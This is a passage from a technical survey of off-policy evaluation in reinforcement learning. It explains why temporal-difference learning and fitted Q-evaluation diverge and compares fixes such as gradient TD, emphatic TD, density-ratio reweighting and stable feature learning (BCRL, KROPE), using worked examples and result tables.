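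|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 6.44 | 8.60 | 5.43 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.77 | −2.07 | 6.9 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

TD converges when the penalty strength is above 0.0634, but all three estimates are negative at every strength. A small penalty first enlarges the weights because bootstrapping feeds the bias back into the targets, whereas in ordinary regression a penalty shrinks them steadily.

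Manek and Kolter also found a data mixture for which no penalty strength does better than guessing zero. In another problem, the best penalty for one mixture was useless or nearly useless for two others, so it is risky to choose η before knowing the data distribution. When they evaluated Zhang and colleagues' error bound on one of their own examples, the bound was correct but allowed an error thousands of times larger than that of guessing zero.

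The effect was milder in neural networks. Manek and Kolter trained 100 networks with three hidden units each on a nine-state version of the problem. The penalty made the results more consistent between runs but increased the average error. At one data mixture, the error rose around η = 0.001 before falling again. They recommend testing penalties over several orders of magnitude, which is difficult without the true values that Wang and colleagues relied on to choose theirs.

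Fellows and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls the current weights towards the target network's copy instead of towards zero. The penalty vanishes once the two agree, so it leaves the solution unchanged. They combine it with a second TD error in which the current weights and the copy swap roles, and prove that some setting of the two terms always makes FQE stable.

In the two-state example with all records from state 1, however, any such setting makes the regression loss concave, so the gradient steps between refreshes move away from the fit. If the loss stays convex, every refresh still enlarges the error. The extra terms therefore do not stop a target network from diverging when M is above 1.

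### Residual gradients

In 1995, Baird proposed residual algorithms, which take into account that the target depends on the same weights as the estimate. With δ for the TD error (target minus estimate), they descend the mean squared Bellman error:

average over records of ( E[δ | s, a] )²

The gradient is a product of two averages over possible next states, which leads to the update

θ ← θ + α δ [ φ(s, a) − γφ(s″, a″) ]

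Here s″ is a second next state, drawn independently of the s′ in δ. In the two-state example with zero rewards and all records from state 1, δ is 0.8w and the bracket is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The update subtracts 0.64αw from the weight, so the weight shrinks, whereas TD would make it grow.

Using the same next state twice changes the objective to the average of δ², which also penalises randomness in the targets. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads with equal probability to B or C, which end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0. At γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 0.45, 1 and 0. With one next state per update, the method converges to 0.45, 0.78 and 0.22, even with a table of values and unlimited data. It moves the values of B and C closer together because this makes A's targets less variable.

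If transitions are deterministic, one sample of the next state is enough. Otherwise, a second sample has to come from a simulator, a learned model or another record of the same state and action. Such matching records are rare in hospital charts, where patients' measurements and doses differ.

Residual gradients can also be slow when γ is close to 1. For a record from state 2, TD reduces the weight by 4(1 − γ)αw, while the residual gradient reduces it by 4(1 − γ)²αw. The residual gradient is 10 times slower at γ = 0.9 and 100 times slower at γ = 0.99.

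### GTD2 and TDC

Sutton, Maei and colleagues introduced two methods in 2009 that need only one next state per record: GTD2, a version of gradient temporal-difference learning, and TDC, TD with gradient correction. Both minimise the mean squared projected Bellman error:

(b − Aθ)ᵀ Σcov⁻¹ (b − Aθ)

This is the mean square of the Bellman error after regression onto the features. When A is invertible, it is zero only at the LSTD solution. Half its negative gradient is AᵀΣcov⁻¹(b − Aθ). Estimating that from single records requires a second weight vector u, which learns to predict the TD error from the features:

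u ← u + β [δ − φ(s, a)·u] φ(s, a)

For fixed θ, u settles at Σcov⁻¹(b − Aθ). The two methods use it differently:

- **GTD2:** θ ← θ + α [φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′)] (φ(s, a)·u)
- **TDC:** θ ← θ + α [δ φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′) (φ(s, a)·u)]

The first part of the TDC update is the ordinary TD step, and the second corrects for the effect of the weights on the target. In the two-state example with all records from state 1 and zero rewards, u settles at 0.8w. The TD part adds 0.8αw and the correction subtracts 1.44αw, so the weight shrinks.

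These methods converge on off-policy data because the error function stays the same throughout training. Its curvature is proportional to AᵀΣcov⁻¹A, which is positive definite for any invertible A, whatever the signs of A's eigenvalues. But the same matrix makes them slow when A is close to singular. At γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, with u already settled, averaged updates halve the error in about this many steps:

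| Share of records from state 1 | TD | Residual gradient | GTD2 or TDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 173 | 173 |
| 20% | 43 | 43 | 920 |
| 34% | Diverges | 28 | 323,000 |
| 100% | Diverges | 10 | 10 |

At a share of exactly one third, A is zero, and GTD2 and TDC make no progress. The residual gradient still finds the correct weight, because it squares each state's error before averaging, so opposite errors cannot cancel. It uses information from the second next state that LSTD, GTD2 and TDC do not use.

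Since GTD2 and TDC reach the LSTD solution, they share its weakness when A is nearly singular. For a fixed log with a moderate number of features, LSTD finds that solution without any learning rates. The gradient methods need less memory because they store only two weight vectors, while LSTD stores a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of features.

The second learning rate β is another drawback. In the two-state example with all records from state 1, TDC converges only if β is more than 0.8 times α, because otherwise the correction lags behind the TD step. GTD2 converges there for any ratio if both rates are small, but it follows the gradient slowly when u learns slowly. Fellows and colleagues write that practitioners commonly find gradient methods ineffective, citing the difficulty of tuning the second rate and the variance the second weights can add.

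Results on Baird's example support the concern about speed. At γ = 0.95, Che and colleagues found that the residual and gradient methods both converged, but more slowly than their own over-parameterised estimate with a target network.

### Regularised and nonlinear gradient methods

Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020) proposed TD with regularised corrections (TDRC) to make gradient methods easier to use. TDRC is TDC with a ridge penalty on the second set of weights, u. A penalty of zero gives TDC, and a very large one suppresses the correction and leaves TD. Because u is zero at the solution, the penalty does not bias the estimate, whereas a penalty on θ would.

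"Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections" reports that, across prediction and control problems with linear and nonlinear estimates, TDRC performed as well as TD where TD worked well and remained sound where TD diverged. The penalty must still be small enough for the problem. In the two-state example with all records from state 1 and γ = 0.9, TDRC converges if the penalty is below 0.8, but at a penalty of 1 the correction is too weak and the weights grow again.

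According to *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, Maei and colleagues extended the gradient methods to nonlinear estimates in 2009. With the network's gradient in place of the feature vector, the error function is no longer convex, so gradient descent can stop at a flat point where the estimate is poor.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that gradient TD methods converge with off-policy data and nonlinear estimates. It reports no known proof that they reach the best solution for a neural network, but says such a proof should be possible under certain conditions on the network. The proof of global convergence it cites for neural TD covers only one class of networks and requires on-policy data.

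## Reweighting the logged data

TD and FQE converge on data that follow the evaluation policy's own long-run distribution. Weighting each record by its density ratio gives other data the same proportions. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, suppose that 90% of the records come from state 1, the evaluation policy starts in state 1, and γ is 0.9. Weights of 0.11 for state 1 and 9 for state 2 restore the policy's proportions of 10% and 90%, which lowers the growth factor from 1.52 to 0.92. Reweighting doesn't change the targets or the function class, but the weights are hard to find.

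### Why correcting the actions is not enough

Each state has two actions. "Left" leads to state 1 and "right" leads to state 2. The evaluation policy always goes right, while the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The estimates are again w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, whatever the action.

The logged data include left moves, which the evaluation policy never makes. TD for state values therefore multiplies each update by the action ratio ρ, the action's probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Here ρ is 2 for right and 0 for left. Instead of using this ratio, methods that learn a Q-function draw the next action from the evaluation policy.

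Both corrections give the right transitions out of each state, but neither changes how often each state occurs in the data. The coin tosses put half the records in state 1, which the evaluation policy would leave at once and never revisit. The growth factor is 1.08, so the estimate diverges.

Multiplying the ratios of all earlier actions in a trajectory would also correct the distribution of states. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) reports that Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta proposed this in 2001 to recover the on-policy guarantee, but that researchers abandoned it for gradient methods because its variance was very high.

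The variance is high even for a less extreme policy. If the evaluation policy goes right 90% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. After 24 coin tosses, the product has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 143,000. A trajectory with equal numbers of left and right moves has a weight of only 0.000005, so a few rare trajectories determine the result. Jiang and Xie note that refinements such as normalising the weights do not remove this exponential dependence on length. But products of ratios do not use the state, so they remain valid when the records omit something that affects the outcome.

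### Emphatic TD

Sutton and colleagues found a weighting that stabilises TD without reproducing the evaluation policy's long-run distribution. Their method, emphatic TD, keeps a running number called the follow-on trace:

Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁

It multiplies each TD step by this trace and by the action ratio:

θ ← θ + αFₜρₜδₜφ(sₜ)

Here δₜ is the TD error. Each recorded state gets weight 1 as a new start, plus discounted weight from the state before it, to the extent that the evaluation policy would have taken the recorded action. On average, the weights match the visits the evaluation policy would make if it started from the states in the data and continued at each step with probability γ.

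In the coin-toss example, the agent is in state 1 only after a left move, so the trace there is always 1. The trace averages 19 in state 2, which therefore receives 95% of the total weight. This raises the matrix A from −0.2 to 3.4, and A must be positive for TD to converge here.

The general proof uses the matrix K = D(I − γP), where D is the diagonal matrix of state weights and P is the evaluation policy's transition matrix. With linear features, A equals ΦᵀKΦ, where each row of Φ contains one state's features. If K is positive definite and the features are linearly independent, A is also positive definite, and averaged TD converges when the learning rate is small enough.

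K has positive diagonal entries and no positive entries elsewhere. For such a matrix, it is enough that every row and every column has a positive sum. Row sums are always positive because γ is below 1. The column sum for a state is its own weight minus γ times the weight that flows into it from all states. With γ = 0.9, the two weightings give:

| Weighting | First row of K | Second row of K | Column sums |
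|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio only | 0.5, −0.45 | 0, 0.05 | 0.5, −0.40 |
| Emphatic | 0.5, −0.45 | 0, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The follow-on trace makes each state's weight equal to its frequency in the data plus γ times the inflow. Subtracting γ times the inflow leaves the frequency, which is positive for every recorded state. The result holds for any non-redundant linear features and any γ below 1.

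On-policy data pass the same test because each column sum is 1 − γ times the state's frequency. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that K also stays positive definite without emphasis if the data are close enough to on-policy. The column test is stricter than necessary. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, it allows up to 10% of the records to come from state 1, while the true limit is 33%.

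Emphatic TD needs only one set of weights and one learning rate, which makes it simpler than GTD2 or TDC. Sutton and colleagues proved that the average update is stable, and they credit Yu with proving that the algorithm converges with probability 1.

The average update is stable, but single updates can be very large. Each move to the right multiplies the trace by 1.8 and adds 1, so the trace reaches 802 after ten such moves in a row and about 287,000 after twenty. Each further move is half as likely but multiplies the squared trace by about 3.24, so the trace has infinite variance even though its mean is 10. Computing the trace also requires unbroken trajectories and the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which would have to be estimated for clinicians.

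### Density ratios from single transitions

Much of this variance is avoidable, because only the average trace in each state matters for stability. Multiplying the averages 1 and 19 by 1 − γ gives 0.1 and 1.9, which are the density ratios when the evaluation policy starts from the recorded states. A researcher can estimate these density ratios without multiplying importance ratios along a trajectory.

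The estimate rests on a balance of visits. If w is the density ratio, every function f of state-action pairs satisfies

average of w(s, a) [f(s, a) − γf(s′, π)] = (1 − γ) × average of f over the starting pairs

If f is 1 for one pair and 0 for all others, the equation sets the discounted visits to that pair equal to its starts plus its discounted arrivals. In the coin-toss example, half of the recorded right moves start in state 1 and half in state 2. No right move arrives in state 1, so the equation for state 1 is 0.5w₁ = 0.05, which gives w₁ = 0.1. The equation for state 2 is 0.05w₂ − 0.45w₁ = 0.05, which gives w₂ = 1.9.

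When there are too many pairs to write an equation for each, researchers choose a class of candidate ratios and a class of test functions f, called critics. They then solve a minimax problem to find the ratio whose largest violation of the balance equation, over all critics, is as small as possible. DualDICE (Nachum et al., 2019) is a well-known method of this type and does not require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

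The critic class must be rich enough to rule out wrong ratios. Suppose the only critic in the example is the feature, with values 1 and 2. The resulting equation, −0.4w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.15, holds for the correct weights (0.1, 1.9), but also for (0, 1.5) and (1, 5.5). A typical guarantee requires the critic class to contain, up to scaling, every violation that a candidate ratio can produce. This requirement resembles Bellman completeness, so the method still needs a restrictive assumption, now about the critic class.

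van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, remove the critics. Their method, FORE, starts from a guess at the ratio and repeatedly recomputes each pair's share of visits as (1 − γ) times its share of starts plus γ times its arrivals under the current guess. Each exact update shrinks the KL divergence from the true ratio by at least a factor of γ. FORE then picks the member of the chosen class that is closest in KL divergence. Because the update and the fit use compatible measures of distance, the class only has to contain the true ratio. FQE lacks this match. The guarantee does assume that the data cover everything the policy visits, and that the ratio is positive throughout the data.

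Once the ratio w is known, one can estimate the policy's value by averaging w times the reward and dividing by 1 − γ. This estimate doesn't bootstrap from a value function, so it avoids the divergence that can occur in value learning. A doubly robust estimate also uses a fitted Q-function and corrects the value it predicts with the weighted average of its TD errors. Apart from sampling noise, the error of this estimate is at most proportional to the product of the errors in the ratio and the Q-function, so it is small if either is accurate.

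### FQE with weighted regressions

A ratio can also repair FQE itself. van der Laan and Kallus proposed stationary-weighted FQE in 2025 and generalised it in the 2026 revision, *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*. The procedure has two stages:

1. Estimate the density ratio w once, by FORE or another method.
2. Run FQE as usual, but multiply each record's squared error by w(s, a) in every regression.

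The first version reweighted the data to match the evaluation policy's stationary distribution, under which each round shrinks distances by a factor of γ, as it would with on-policy data. The revision instead matches the distribution of discounted visits that start from the states in the data and follow the evaluation policy, with a discount β that may differ from γ. When β = γ, this is the same distribution over states that emphatic TD targets on average.

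The convergence proof is short. The weighted distribution d consists of new starts, with total weight 1 − β, and arrivals from d itself, with total weight β. No pair can therefore be more than 1/β times as common one step later as it is in d. In the terms used earlier for one-step shift, the spectral constant C is at most 1/β. For a closed, convex function class, each round multiplies distances by at most

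γ/√β

This factor is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ². With β = γ = 0.9, it is 0.949. A larger β brings it closer to γ but can make the weights more variable.

The limit's error is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best function in the class, or 19.5 times at these settings. Unweighted regression has no such general bound. If the class allows adding any constant, and the visits start where the evaluation policy starts, exact weights with β = γ give the right policy value even when the Q-function is wrong for individual states and actions.

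With estimated weights and finite data, the bound on the error after K rounds has four parts:

κᴷ × initial distance from the limit + best achievable error/(1 − γ/√β) + sampling error + weight error

Here κ = (1 + γ/√β)/2. The last part grows with the product of the weights' relative error and the Bellman residual, which is the distance between the Bellman target and its weighted fit. It is zero if the weights are exact or the function class is Bellman complete. Ordinary FQE is equivalent to setting every weight to 1, and more data does not reduce the relative error of those weights.

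Realizability also makes weight errors less harmful, because the true Q-function equals its own Bellman target and so fits perfectly under any weights. In the opening example, the correct weight for state 2 is 81 times that for state 1, but FQE reaches the true value with any factor above 18. The estimated weights still must not be close to zero for state-action pairs that matter for evaluating the policy. The theorem also assumes that the ratio and the Q-function are estimated from separate records, and its convexity condition excludes standard neural networks.

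Large weights reduce the usable information. With weights of 0.11 and 9, 1,000 records carry about as much information as 123 equally weighted ones. The 2026 revision suggests raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 to reduce their spread. A power of 0.75 raises the effective number of records to about 176, and FQE still converges. At a power of 0.5, the weights differ by a factor of only 9, and FQE diverges again.

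### What the experiments tested

The first experiment adapted Baird's seven-state problem. The researchers lowered the probability that the behaviour policy takes the evaluation policy's action in steps. As overlap between the policies fell, ordinary FQE converged more slowly, especially at γ = 0.99 and 0.999. The weighted version converged fast at every level of overlap.

The second experiment used random problems with 100 states, four actions and five possible next states per action. Each dataset had 10,000 transitions from uniformly drawn states. Five features represented the true Q-function exactly, but the function class was almost never Bellman complete. Over 200 rounds and 50 random problems per setting, ordinary FQE diverged once γ exceeded about 0.92, while the weighted version remained stable up to the highest value tested, 0.99. At moderate discount factors, where ordinary FQE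 converged, weighting reduced accuracy somewhat, as expected from the smaller effective sample.

Both experiments used exact ratios, computed from the known transition probabilities. They therefore isolate the effect of the weighting but leave out the practical difficulty of estimating the ratios. An additional run on the random problems used ratios estimated by DualDICE, which made the early rounds somewhat less accurate but still prevented divergence. However, these problems were small enough to solve DualDICE's minimax problem in closed form.

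The revision added a harder test with weights learned by FORE, in a version of CartPole that restarts after each failure. Each of 50 datasets had 25,000 transitions, and γ was 0.98. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and lowered the error in 44 of the datasets. The learned weights kept a median of 76% of the effective sample, which suggests a fairly mild shift. Learned weights can therefore improve accuracy, but this experiment did not test whether they stop divergence under severe shift.

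### Reweighting only as far as stability requires

Convergence often doesn't require fully correcting the data distribution. In 2011, Kolter proposed changing the distribution only until a contraction condition holds, but his algorithm had to solve a semidefinite program, a computationally demanding matrix optimisation, for every batch. *Projected Off-Policy Q-Learning (POP-QL) for Stabilizing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roderick, Manek, Berkenkamp and Kolter, 2023) reduced the computation enough to make the idea practical for deep networks.

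Of the distributions that satisfy Kolter's condition, POP-QL looks for the one, q, that is closest to the data in KL divergence. The solution multiplies each pair's frequency by the exponential of a score computed from the pair's current and next features. The method uses gradient descent to learn the two matrices that define this score, alongside the Q-function.

A change to the two-state example shows the saving. Let state 2 lead back to state 1, so that the evaluation policy spends half its time in each, and let 90% of the records come from state 1. Kolter's condition, that Σcr not exceed Σcov in magnitude, holds here when state 1 has at most two thirds of the weight. At γ = 0.9:

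| Weighting | Weights for states 1 and 2 | Growth factor | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1.38 | 100% |
| Smallest sufficient change | 0.74 and 3.33 | 0.90 | 62% |
| Full correction | 0.56 and 5 | 0.72 | 36% |

In the original example, by contrast, the condition would remove all weight from state 1, which is far more than FQE needs.

Roderick and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy on Frozen Lake, a small grid task, using a linear Q-function and data that they gradually shifted away from that policy. Ordinary Q-learning diverged as the shift grew, but POP-QL did not. In their other experiments, they also learned and constrained the policy, so only the reweighting part of the method applies to a fixed evaluation policy. POP-QL beat many methods in those experiments when the data came from poor policies, such as random ones, but struggled to match the best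 methods when the data came from near-expert policies.

### Weights that match value functions

A density ratio balances visits for every possible function, but policy evaluation needs the balance only for one, the true Q-function. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, use this for problems that end after H decisions. Q-MMR gives each record its own weight and works forward from the first stage. At stage h, it chooses weights so that, as nearly as possible,

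average of wₕ f(sₕ, aₕ) = average of wₕ₋₁ f(sₕ, π)

for every f in the function class. The estimate is the sum over stages of the average weighted reward.

This works because each reward equals Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) − Q^π(sₕ₊₁, π) on average. The matching condition turns the second term into the first term of the next stage, so successive terms cancel and only the starting value remains. Q^π is unknown, but under realizability it is among the functions that the weights match. The argument requires neither Bellman completeness nor accurate density ratios. Li and Jiang's bound also does not depend explicitly on the complexity of the class. It grows with the remaining mismatch and with the root-mean-square size of the weights.

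For linear classes, Q-MMR gives the same answer as linear FQE, so it has the same amplification. If every record in the original two-state example comes from state 1, the weights have to scale a feature of 1 to match a next feature of 2, so they double at each stage. With discounting at γ = 0.9, they grow 1.8-fold per stage, which is FQE's growth factor. After ten stages they reach 357 and multiply any noise in the rewards by that amount. Q-MMR's advantage is that an analyst can see the weights without knowing the true value.

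### When the needed records are missing

Weighting can increase the influence of rare records but cannot add missing ones. If all the data in the two-state example come from state 1, every weighting leaves FQE's growth factor at 1.8, because the records share a weight that cancels in the regression. Q-MMR, like LSTD, can still extrapolate to state 2, but only by relying on realizability.

Roderick and colleagues distinguish instability caused by the proportions of the data from support mismatch, where the data lack state-action pairs that the policy uses. Reweighting addresses the instability. POP-QL handles support mismatch by changing the policy, which isn't possible when the policy is fixed.

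For such cases, van der Laan and Kallus offer a version of FORE that counts visits only until the policy reaches a pair that a learned classifier judges the data not to cover. If no reward is negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, and the share of visits counted indicates how much the data support. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy starts in state 1, which gives a reward of 0.5. With no records from state 2 and γ = 0.9, the method counts 10% of the visits and gives a lower bound of 0.5, while the true value could be as high as 9.5.

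## Learning representations that keep the iteration stable

Whether FQE converges depends on the features as well as on the log and the policy. In the two-state example, suppose that all records come from state 1 and γ is 0.9. The rewards are −0.8 and 0.2, so the true values are 1 and 2. Three choices of a single feature give these results:

| Feature of states 1 and 2 | FQE growth factor | Estimates at the fixed point |
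|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.80 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.90 | −8 and −8 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | −0.8 and 0 |

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) diverges with the only feature that can represent the true values, and the two stable features give wrong value estimates. A learned representation therefore has to be both stable and accurate.

### Features that the transitions preserve

Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, asked which features make TD converge when the data and the policy are fixed. Their main answer is invariant features, meaning that whenever the features can represent a function, they can also represent its expected value one step later.

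Both stable features in the table have this property. After one step, (1, 1) stays (1, 1), and (1, 0) becomes (0, 0). The feature (1, 2) lacks the property because it becomes (2, 2).

With invariant features, regression leaves the next-step values unchanged, as it does under Bellman completeness. Every eigenvalue of the iteration matrix M therefore has magnitude at most γ whenever the data make Σcov invertible. FQE then converges, and TD does too if the features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled in the data.

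Ghosh and Bellemare based their analysis on the eigenvalues of LSTD's matrix A, and Wu and colleagues later corrected two of their claims. Linearly independent features do not guarantee a unique fixed point, because A can still be singular. TD is guaranteed to converge if A's eigenvalues have positive real parts, but this condition is not necessary. For example, if a third of the records come from state 1 and all rewards are zero, A is zero and TD stays at its starting weight, so it converges, but to an arbitrary answer. The guarantee for invariant features still holds because it depends only on the condition being sufficient.

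Several ways of building features from the policy's transition matrix P^π were already in use. They differ in how well they preserve its eigenvalues:

- **Singular vectors** of P^π, or of the matrix of discounted future visits, give a close approximation with few features. But the approximation can have larger eigenvalues than the original, so TD can diverge.
- **Schur vectors** are orthogonal vectors ordered so that the first d of them always span an invariant space. They are stable for every d.
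- **Krylov features** are the expected rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on. After orthogonalisation, they are nearly invariant if the first d expected rewards predict the next one well.

A representation must be very close to invariant to guarantee stability. Let ε be the largest relative error regression makes in representing a function's next-step values. Ghosh and Bellemare's condition is ε < (1 − γ)/(γκ), where κ ≥ 1 measures how far the eigenvectors of P^π are from orthogonal. At γ = 0.99, the error must be below about 1% even in the best case, κ = 1.

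Another approach excludes the functions that can grow. TD converges, however the features are parameterised, if every function v in the class satisfies

average of v(s, a) v(s′, a′) < (1/γ) × average of v(s, a)²

This can exclude the functions we need. With half the records from each state and γ = 0.9, Ghosh and Bellemare's construction splits the two-state problem into the features (1, 2.41) and (1, −0.41) and discards the first. The remaining feature always gives the two states values of opposite sign, so it cannot closely approximate the values 1 and 2.

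They compared these methods in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. The evaluation policy heads for a reward in one corner and acts randomly 10% of the time, and the data come from a policy that always acts randomly. Singular vectors of the visit matrix had low error but were unstable for most small numbers of features. The raw and orthogonalised Krylov features represent the same functions and had the same error, but their stability differed drastically. Schur features were stable and accurate, but needed about ten times as much data to estimate as singular vectors did. The features that excluded growing functions lost information about the reward and never regained it.

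Networks could also learn the stable features by gradient descent. A small linear network approximated the Schur features by predicting its own features one step ahead, with targets from a slowly updated copy of itself. It approximated the Krylov features by predicting future rewards.

### Learning Bellman complete features

Invariance does not guarantee that the features can represent the reward, which is why the estimates of −8 were so far off. If invariant features also represent the reward, the linear class is Bellman complete. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, turned these two requirements into a training loss. Their method, BCRL, trains a network φ together with a matrix G and a vector ρ to minimise

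average of ‖Gφ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π)‖² + average of (ρ·φ(s, a) − r)² − λ log det Σcov

The first term requires the current features to predict the discounted next features linearly, and the second requires them to predict the reward. For fixed features, the best G is the transpose of M, so BCRL in effect learns the iteration matrix along with the representation.

The iteration can be unstable even when the prediction is perfect. When all records come from state 1, the feature (1, 2) makes the first two terms zero, with G = 1.8 and ρ = −0.8. The theory excludes this solution by requiring the norm of G to be below 1, but the loss above does not enforce that requirement.

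The third term encourages coverage. Without it, the network could make the first term small by shrinking its features or making them redundant, especially if rewards are rare. The log determinant falls towards minus infinity as any feature direction disappears from the data. Chang and colleagues' analysis uses the smallest eigenvalue of Σcov instead, because their error bound grows as that eigenvalue shrinks.

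When transitions are random, this loss favours features that vary little. Residual-gradient methods that use a single next state have the same bias. Chang and colleagues correct for it by training a second, more flexible predictor of the next features and subtracting its error, which estimates the part of the loss due to random transitions.

They proved that the error of the final estimate shrinks as 1/√n in the number of records n, if at least one representation available to the network is complete and well covered. FQE on the whole network class lacks this guarantee under the same assumption, because one good representation does not make the whole class complete.

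The experiments used camera images from four simulated robot tasks. The data came from a policy that earned about a quarter of the evaluation policy's reward. Chang and colleagues froze the learned features and ran linear FQE on them. The error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds when the features came from CURL or SPR, two general-purpose representation methods, but not when they came from BCRL. Poor coverage was not the only cause, because FQE with CURL and SPR features still diverged after the researchers added an equal number of records from the evaluation policy, which limited the density ratio to 2.

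On one task, removing the coverage term from the loss left some feature directions nearly absent from the data and made the estimates worse. On another, training on the coverage term without the loss's other term also made them worse. The full method was about as accurate as FQE with a network trained end to end, and more accurate for states later in a trajectory.

### Behavioural similarity

BCRL was hard to tune when Pavse and colleagues tested it in 2025. Its accuracy depended heavily on the learning rates for the network and both predictors, the number of features and the weight on the coverage term.

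KROPE relies on behavioural similarity. Two state-action pairs are alike if they give similar rewards and the evaluation policy leads from them to pairs that are also alike. For example, two patients with different charts could count as similar if the dosing rule would control their glucose equally well from then on.

KROPE builds on ROPE, which Pavse and Hanna introduced in 2023. ROPE learns features whose distances reflect this kind of similarity, freezes them and runs FQE on top. It reduced divergence, but its authors did not explain why. KROPE replaces distances with a similarity score, or kernel, which makes the effect on M easier to analyse. For two state-action pairs x and y,

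k(x, y) = 1 − |r(x) − r(y)|/(r_max − r_min) + γ E[k(x′, y′)]

Here x′ and y′ are independent draws of the next pairs under the evaluation policy. The equation resembles the Bellman equation, with similarity in place of value, and for the same reason it has exactly one solution. In the first section's problem, where staying in state 2 pays 1 and everything else pays 0, the solution at γ = 0.9 is:

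| | 1, stay | 1, move | 2, move | 2, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1, move | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 2, move | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 2, stay | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

KROPE learns feature vectors whose dot products equal these scores. "1, stay" and "2, move" get identical features because they give the same reward and both lead to "1, move". Their true values are also both 8.1. Three features are enough to reproduce the table.

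### Why exact KROPE features are stable

Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per state-action pair, so that P^πΦ contains the expected next features. The kernel equation becomes

ΦΦᵀ = K₁ + γ(P^πΦ)(P^πΦ)ᵀ

where K₁ contains the reward similarities. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each entry of K₁ is 1 − |a − b| = min(a, b) + min(1 − a, 1 − b). Both minimum functions are valid kernels, so K₁ has no negative eigenvalues. Dropping it therefore gives an inequality for any list c of weights on the pairs:

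‖Φᵀc‖² ≥ γ‖(P^πΦ)ᵀc‖²

The inequality limits a weighted sum of next features to at most 1/√γ times the length of the same sum of current features, or 1.054 times at γ = 0.9. This excludes the two-state counterexample, where the next feature is twice as long as the current one.

By a standard result in linear algebra, the inequality implies that some matrix W with norm at most 1 satisfies

√γ P^πΦ = ΦW

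Let D be the diagonal matrix of data frequencies. Then Σcov = ΦᵀDΦ and Σcr = ΦᵀDP^πΦ, and if Σcov is invertible,

M = γ Σcov⁻¹ ΦᵀDP^πΦ = √γ Σcov⁻¹ ΦᵀDΦW = √γ W

The data frequencies cancel, and the spectral radius of M is at most √γ for any dataset. Pavse and colleagues reach the same bound by showing that MMᵀ has no eigenvalue above γ. Their proof treats the singular values of M as eigenvalues, but the conclusion holds because no eigenvalue can exceed the largest singular value in magnitude. The bound on the singular values also means that each round shrinks the length of the weight error, so the error cannot grow even temporarily.

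The equation √γ P^πΦ = ΦW also means the features are invariant in Ghosh and Bellemare's sense, so the spectral radius is at most γ, a tighter bound than √γ.

Pavse and colleagues also prove a form of Bellman completeness for functions that are constant on groups of pairs with zero KROPE distance between them. Their proof assumes that every group has a different reward. Without this assumption, the average features of the next pairs might not determine which groups those pairs belong to. The assumption is restrictive and fails even in the example above, where "1, move" and "1, stay" belong to different groups but both have reward 0.

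Linear estimates do not need it. Exact KROPE features can represent any function of the reward, including the reward itself, because ΦΦᵀ can produce every function that K₁ can. Since the features are also invariant, the linear class is complete.

The main limitation is that an exact solution needs at least as many features as there are distinct rewards, because K₁ alone has that many independent rows. In a robot task, almost every record can have its own reward. Pavse and colleagues' robot experiments used fewer features than the state-action input has dimensions, so the network could only approximate the kernel, and the theorem does not cover the result.

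### Training KROPE

KROPE trains its network on pairs of records. For records 1 and 2, the loss is the average of

[ 1 − |r₁ − r₂|/(r_max − r_min) + γ φ̄(x₁′)·φ̄(x₂′) − φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) ]²

where φ̄ comes from a target network. In the experiments, this loss had a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary FQE loss had a weight of 0.9. The researchers then froze the features and ran linear FQE on them.

They first measured stability directly on small random problems with 40 state-action pairs. With up to 30 features, every KROPE run had a spectral radius below 1. BCRL stayed stable up to 40 features but represented the true values poorly. With 50 features, all methods were unstable.

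When there are more features than pairs, Σcov is singular, so M requires a substitute for the inverse. This doesn't necessarily cause divergence. Wu and colleagues show that if the 40 feature vectors are linearly independent, the LSTD system has a solution for every reward function, though not a unique one. With an exact pseudoinverse, the spectral radius would then be γ, as it is for a table. The failures at 50 features therefore probably came from nearly redundant learned features, which make numerical inversion unreliable.

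The larger test used 13 datasets of 100,000 transitions from simulated control tasks, at γ = 0.99. The error is the squared error for the starting states, divided by the squared error from using a random policy's value instead. Pavse and colleagues counted a method as diverged if this ratio reached 10. Averaged over 20 runs per dataset, the results were:

| Features trained by | Datasets where linear FQE diverged | Datasets with an error of at most 0.1 |
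|---|---|---|
| FQE alone | 10 | 2 |
| BCRL | 7 | 0 |
| BCRL without the coverage term | 6 | 0 |
| FQE + BEER | 10 | 1 |
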